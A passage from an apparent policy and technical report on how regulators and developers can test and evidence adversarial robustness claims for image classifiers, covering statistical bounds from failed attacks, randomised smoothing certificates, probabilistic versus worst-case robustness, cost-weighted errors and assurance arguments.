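| DORA | Financial firms' computer systems | Through simulated attacks | Penetration tests, no robustness score | Binding |
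| Market Abuse Regulation | Conduct of traders and others | Prohibits misleading orders and reports | None for models | Binding |

### Would a CIFAR-10 score count as evidence?

None of these laws and standards treats a CIFAR-10 score as proof of compliance, but they don't forbid developers from submitting one. A company could reasonably cite the score in its technical documents to explain why it chose a particular training method.

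A CIFAR-10 robustness score is limited evidence that a deployed system meets these requirements. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security measures that fit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a test with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on pictures of animals and vehicles doesn't represent those of a mammography program. UN Regulation 155 requires tests of the protections in the vehicle. Even SR 26-2, which doesn't mention attacks, warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk and may call for further analysis.

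A reviewer might still give the score too much weight, particularly if it is the only number in the file. This depends partly on the reviewer's expertise. Under the Omnibus, organisations that want to assess high-risk systems must specify which technologies they can assess, and systems that process images and video have a separate code. The code doesn't require experience with adaptive attacks, although a reviewer without that experience could easily miss a weak evaluation.

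### Should rules name the tests?

If a rule requires only "appropriate" robustness, each developer can choose an attack that its model happens to withstand. Even the choice of software library can make a strong attack weak, as in the comparison that Cinà and colleagues summarised. If the rule names a test, products can be compared and small companies know in advance what they have to do. Regulators already name tests in related areas. For example, the EU's rules on speed assistance include road tests of how reliably a car identifies the speed limit, though these tests use ordinary signs.

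The objection to requiring a test is that companies will design their models to pass it. In the ImageNet experiments by Kang, Sun and colleagues, a rule based on ℓ∞ robustness would have favoured a model that did worse against other attacks. A test can also miss the errors a defence causes, as with the filter that blocked nearly all the real signs along with many fake ones.

Fixed tests can also become outdated. AutoAttack was a sensible choice in 2020, but adaptive attacks have since lowered some of the scores it gave. Lawmakers can't revise a regulation every time someone publishes a better attack. A weak test in a harmonised standard would be especially harmful, because a product that passed it would be presumed to comply. Where a product law allows it, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards for all the requirements may even avoid an outside assessment.

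Risk assessment handles the variety of attacks better, because a car manufacturer can concentrate on posters and a hospital supplier on altered files. But the company that writes the assessment also pays for any weakness it finds, so it has an incentive to assume a weak attacker. An outside reviewer may find it hard to show that the company should have assumed a stronger one.

It is probably better to put the duty and the procedure in law, and the attacks in a list that experts can update. The law would require a stated attacker, a test of the whole product and an independent tester who may design new attacks. The list would set the minimum attacks to test for each kind of product, such as printed signs for cars or altered image files for scanners. There is a precedent for this division, since the Commission can already update the list of technology codes for assessors without a new act of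 Parliament.

If a classifier fails any test on the list, assessors should reject the claim that it is robust. Passing every test should only allow the assessment to continue, because fixed tests, including AutoAttack, are much better at finding weak defences than at confirming that a defence is robust.

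## How much testing does a robustness claim need?

Nobody can test the claim "our sign recognition is robust", because it leaves out what counts as a failure and who causes it. A testable claim has six parts. The right-hand column gives an invented example for a car.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Sign recognition in one car model, with one software version |
| Conditions | Daylight, dry weather, up to 50 km/h |
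| Attacker | Someone who can put one printed poster, up to 60 by 60 centimetres, beside the road |
| Harm | The car displays a false speed limit |
| Rate | On at most 1% of passes |
| Confidence | 95% |

The developer should write all six down before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the conditions and the attacker to fit what the system withstood.

### What failed attacks show

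Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ runs fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were above the bound, $n$ tests in a row would pass less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximate bound 3/n to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in $n$ operations, provided $n$ is above 30.

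| Failed runs, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Most of the printed attacks on the four production cars failed in all three trials. An attack that works half the time would fail all three trials one time in eight.

One success in 299 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. With that one success, the developer would have needed 473 runs to get the bound down to 1%. Testers should fix the number of runs in advance, since otherwise they could stop when the results look good.

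The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a team tests ten posters 30 times each, and each poster either always works or never does. Repeating a test then adds no information, so if all 300 runs fail, the bound is 26%, the same as for ten runs.

After three failed runs, 63% is an upper bound on the attack's success rate, not an estimate of it, and a developer who puts 63% into a cost calculation may buy an unnecessary defence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious figures can backfire in later decisions. They recommend starting from a prior, a statement of how likely each success rate seemed before the test, and basing it on everything already known. The choice of prior matters a lot when there are few runs. After three failures, two common priors meant to be neutral give average success rates of 20%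 and 12.5%.

Combining bounds makes them even more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an attack has to fool both a camera and a monitor, the two fail independently, and each has resisted 30 attacks. Multiplying their bounds gives an upper bound of 0.9% on the chance that an attack fools both, but calculating one bound from all 60 runs gives about 0.24%.

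### An attacker who keeps looking

These figures apply only to the attacks the testers tried. Suppose each of the 299 failed runs used a different poster, so the developer can say at most 1% of such posters work. If the true figure is 1%, an attacker who tries 299 posters of the same kind has a 95% chance of finding one that works, because $1-0.99^{299} \approx 0.95$. Morgulis and colleagues screened about 1,500 designs before they printed any.

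A real attacker would do better than the old posters used in these tests, because he can learn from near misses or design an adaptive attack for this particular car. More runs with the old posters can't show how well a new one would work.

A claim about an attacker therefore has to limit the success of his best attack:

$$r = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; P_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}(\text{harm}\mid a, c).$$

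The attacker chooses $a$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks he could carry out, but he doesn't choose $c$, which stands for the light, the angle and everything else that varies from one pass to the next. Testers can approximate $r$ by searching for the strongest attack and then measuring that attack on new runs, because an attack that did best out of hundreds in the search probably did so partly by luck. They should also report how long they searched and what they knew, because the result depends on the quality of the search.

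### Certificates

Within a precisely defined set of changes, a mathematical guarantee can replace the search. Randomised smoothing is a popular way to get one for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn an ordinary classifier into a "smoothed" one, which returns whatever class the ordinary one gives most often when random noise covers the image. To certify an image, they do the following:

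1. Make 100 copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and note the most common answer, say "cat".
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the classifier calls a cat.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of "cat", with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, certify the answer "cat" up to the radius $R$ below. Otherwise give no answer.

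$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 97,870 of the 100,000 copies "cat". Then $p_A$ is about 97.7%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2, and $R$ is about 0.5. No change to the image with a straight-line (ℓ2) length below 0.5 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, apart from a 0.1% chance that the sampling was misleading.

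The guarantee works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a change of length $\|\delta\|_2$, the probability of "cat" is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.5 is two standard deviations, so the probability can fall to $\Phi(2-2)$, or one half, at which point another class could overtake it. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

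But a radius of 0.5 is small. It doesn't cover turning even one white pixel black, which changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, let alone adding a sticker. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, the certificate covers changes of up to about 2.3 steps per value, well short of the usual 8. Covering every 8-step change would take a radius of 1.74. With this noise level and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 0.95, even if every copy gets the same answer. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture.

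On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%, meaning that it classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certificate at least that large. It classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12%. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card from 2018, and an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, but a company can also put a noise-removing program in front of a classifier it already has, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

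A smoothed classifier abstains when no answer is clearly ahead, which in a car may mean ignoring a stop sign. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can often force it to abstain with a change just inside the certified radius.

Other methods give certificates without sampling, and so without its small chance of error. They build the network so that its scores can change only at a limited rate. The certified radius is the top score's lead divided by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this approach in *LipNeXt* to certify 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, with 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images. On the larger photographs in ImageNet, they certified 22.4% at a radius of 1, less than the 37% that Cohen and colleagues had reported for smoothing seven years earlier.

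### Does a certificate make a model secure?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues mainly that a certificate measures how far an image is from one that gets a different answer, not whether the current answer is right. Even an image that someone has already altered can have a certificate. The paper gives the example of a classifier that names the same class for every image, with a probability of 75%. Randomised smoothing would certify all its answers to a radius of 0.17 at the noise level above, although only 10% of them would be right on CIFAR-10.

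They also object that a certificate covers only changes measured in one way, while an attacker may make another kind of change, such as rotating the picture. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because anyone who can see a certificate learns where not to look for adversarial examples. Above all, they fear that companies will see the word "guaranteed" and drop other precautions, which would make certificates "security theater".

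The best reply is that certificates are an improvement even if they aren't perfect. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but I think the reply is stronger than they make it. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers on labelled test images, so a classifier that always names one class would score only 10%. The objection about altered images applies to certificates issued during use, when nobody knows the right label, but it doesn't undermine certified accuracy as evidence before a product goes on sale.

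A certificate also gives a lower bound on robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certified accuracy with the results of actual attacks on a program that looks for intruders in network traffic. Measured robustness was higher in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because the measured figure left out traffic that the program had misclassified before the attack. The attacks were also fixed and had been prepared on a different model.

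Cullen and colleagues present no study of users to support the worry about complacency, but it is plausible and easy to guard against by printing the permitted changes next to the certified accuracy. The mismatch between certified and real changes is harder to fix. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing now extends to other norms and to geometric changes, but not to every change an attacker could make. Developers still depend mostly on attack tests for stickers and posters.

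### Should the test use the worst case or a random one?

A certificate and AutoAttack both concern the worst change within a limit, whereas probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model stays correct when the change is random. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness for 229 models. The table shows three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each colour value by a random amount up to the stated limit. The last two columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

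| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network withstands nearly all small random changes but no deliberate attacks, and a company could truthfully advertise either result.

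Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods, but this depends on how strong the noise is. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all test images that a network gets right both with and without noise. For noise up to 0.03, that share is 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. For noise up to 0.12, it is 44.6% for the ordinary network and 79.5% for the adversarially trained one. A developer who expects only faint noise and no attackers would do better with the ordinary network, or with the one trained on random noise, which reaches 93.3% for noise up to 0.03.

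Probabilistic robustness is the right measure for accidents such as a dirty lens or an ageing scanner, as long as the tester draws the changes from real lenses and scanners. Security claims need a worst-case measure instead, because attackers don't choose their changes at random. Many physical attacks need both measures, because the attacker chooses the poster but can't control the light, which depends on the weather. The formula for $r$ therefore has a maximum over attacks and a probability over conditions.

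### Counting the errors that matter

Suppose we test two sign classifiers on 1,000 attacked pictures each. Model A makes 260 errors, and in ten of them it reads a stop sign as a speed limit. Model B makes 200 errors, including 40 of that kind. B has the higher robust accuracy, 80% compared with 74%. But if we weight each of these stop-sign errors 100 times as heavily as any other error, A's weighted error total is 1,250 and B's is 4,160.

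*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* introduced this idea for certified neural networks. Earlier work on attackers with unequal goals had covered only simple classifiers, such as spam filters. The developer fills in a matrix $C$, in which $C_{jk}$ is the cost of letting an attacker turn class $j$ into class $k$. The average cost over $N$ relevant images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k\neq y_i} C_{y_i k}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\text{no certificate rules out class } k \text{ for image } i\big].$$

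Training then reduces this cost together with the ordinary loss. In one test, with a budget of 2/255, the only error that counted was classifying a cat as an airplane. The share of cat images not certified against this error fell from 9.3% to 2.6%, and the error rate on unaltered images fell from 31.8% to 28.6%. The gains were generally larger when fewer kinds of error counted, because the network could give up robustness to the other errors.

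The formula adds up the costs of all the wrong classes an attacker might reach, but an attacker can cause only one wrong answer at a time. To model a determined attacker, it would be better to count only the reachable error with the highest cost. The costs have to come from the application. The paper calls CIFAR-10 a toy dataset with no obvious costs for a real security use, and a hospital or carmaker would have to work out its own.

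### Putting the evidence together

An assurance argument connects a claim to its evidence step by step, so that a reviewer can find the weakest step. For the poster claim at the start, it could go like this:

1. **Threat model.** The developer explains why a poster is a realistic attack, what the attacker knows, and which attacks the claim leaves out. Every later test takes its limits from here.
2. **Model tests.** Engineers attack the sign recognition model in software, where thousands of attempts cost little. These tests weed out bad models and produce the strongest poster designs. Certificates belong here if the changes they cover are relevant.
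3. **System tests.** The team prints the best designs and drives the real car past them. If the strongest one fails in 299 independent runs, the bound for that design under those conditions is 1%.
4. **Independent red team.** People who didn't build the system, and who don't lose money if it fails, try to break it with attacks of their own. A report such as "no successful attack in 60 working days, with full access to the model" describes their effort. It can't be turned into a percentage.
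5. **Monitoring.** After the launch, the cars report signs that disagree with the map. This can reveal attacks that no tester thought of and help estimate how common attacks are. The developer also has to plant some known attacks, because silence means little if the monitor would have missed them.
6. **Retesting.** A software update creates a new system, and the old bound doesn't automatically apply to it. Repeating 299 runs for 12 updates a year would take 3,588 runs. A developer could replay recorded drives after small updates and repeat the road tests whenever the model, camera or tracker changes, but the argument should say who decides which updates are small.

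More evidence for one step can't make up for skipping another. Another million attacks in software wouldn't show what the car does at the roadside, and 10,000 runs with a weak poster wouldn't replace a red team. Cullen and colleagues similarly see certificates as one part of an organisation's security, alongside rules, screening and human operators. They add that monitoring is continuous work under current risk-management standards.

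The table ranks claims from easiest to hardest to support. Each claim needs its own evidence, plus any evidence from the rows above that its argument relies on.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack and adaptive attacks, with the same budget and an ordinary model for comparison | A better attack within the budget |
| No permitted change alters these answers | Certified accuracy, with the radius and norm | The attacker makes a different kind of change |
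| The method works on this kind of image | The same tests on road signs, scans or other real inputs | The attacker can't make these changes, or can make worse ones |
| The model resists attacks that someone could carry out | Printed signs, altered stored files or other realistic attacks, weighted by cost | The rest of the system prevents the harm or adds to it |
| The system resists the attacks tried | Enough independent runs of the whole system, with the harm measured | An attacker finds a better attack |
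| The deployed system resists this attacker | An independent red team, monitoring and retesting, on top of the system tests | Conditions or attackers outside the stated claim |

The second row is an exception to the general order. Its guarantee is stronger than anything in the later rows, but it covers a narrower set of changes.

### Rewriting an impact statement

Reddy and colleagues, who copied features of primate vision, listed "autonomous vehicles immune to misleading by malicious agents" as a possible benefit of robust models. Their experiments belong in the first row of the table. A version that they could support would be:

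On CIFAR-10, both mechanisms made classifiers harder to fool with pixel changes of up to about 5/255. They protected less well than adversarial training, and accuracy fell to roughly zero when the changes reached about 13/255. We did not test road signs, printed attacks or vehicles, so we do not know whether the mechanisms would help there. The next step would be to test them on photographs of altered signs.

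The new version is longer and less exciting, but an engineer at a car company could act on it. Another safe option is to claim nothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) mentions many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". That can't mislead anyone, but it doesn't tell the engineer which test to run next. The researchers would need at least the evidence in the fifth row to put vehicles back into the statement as a result rather than a hope.
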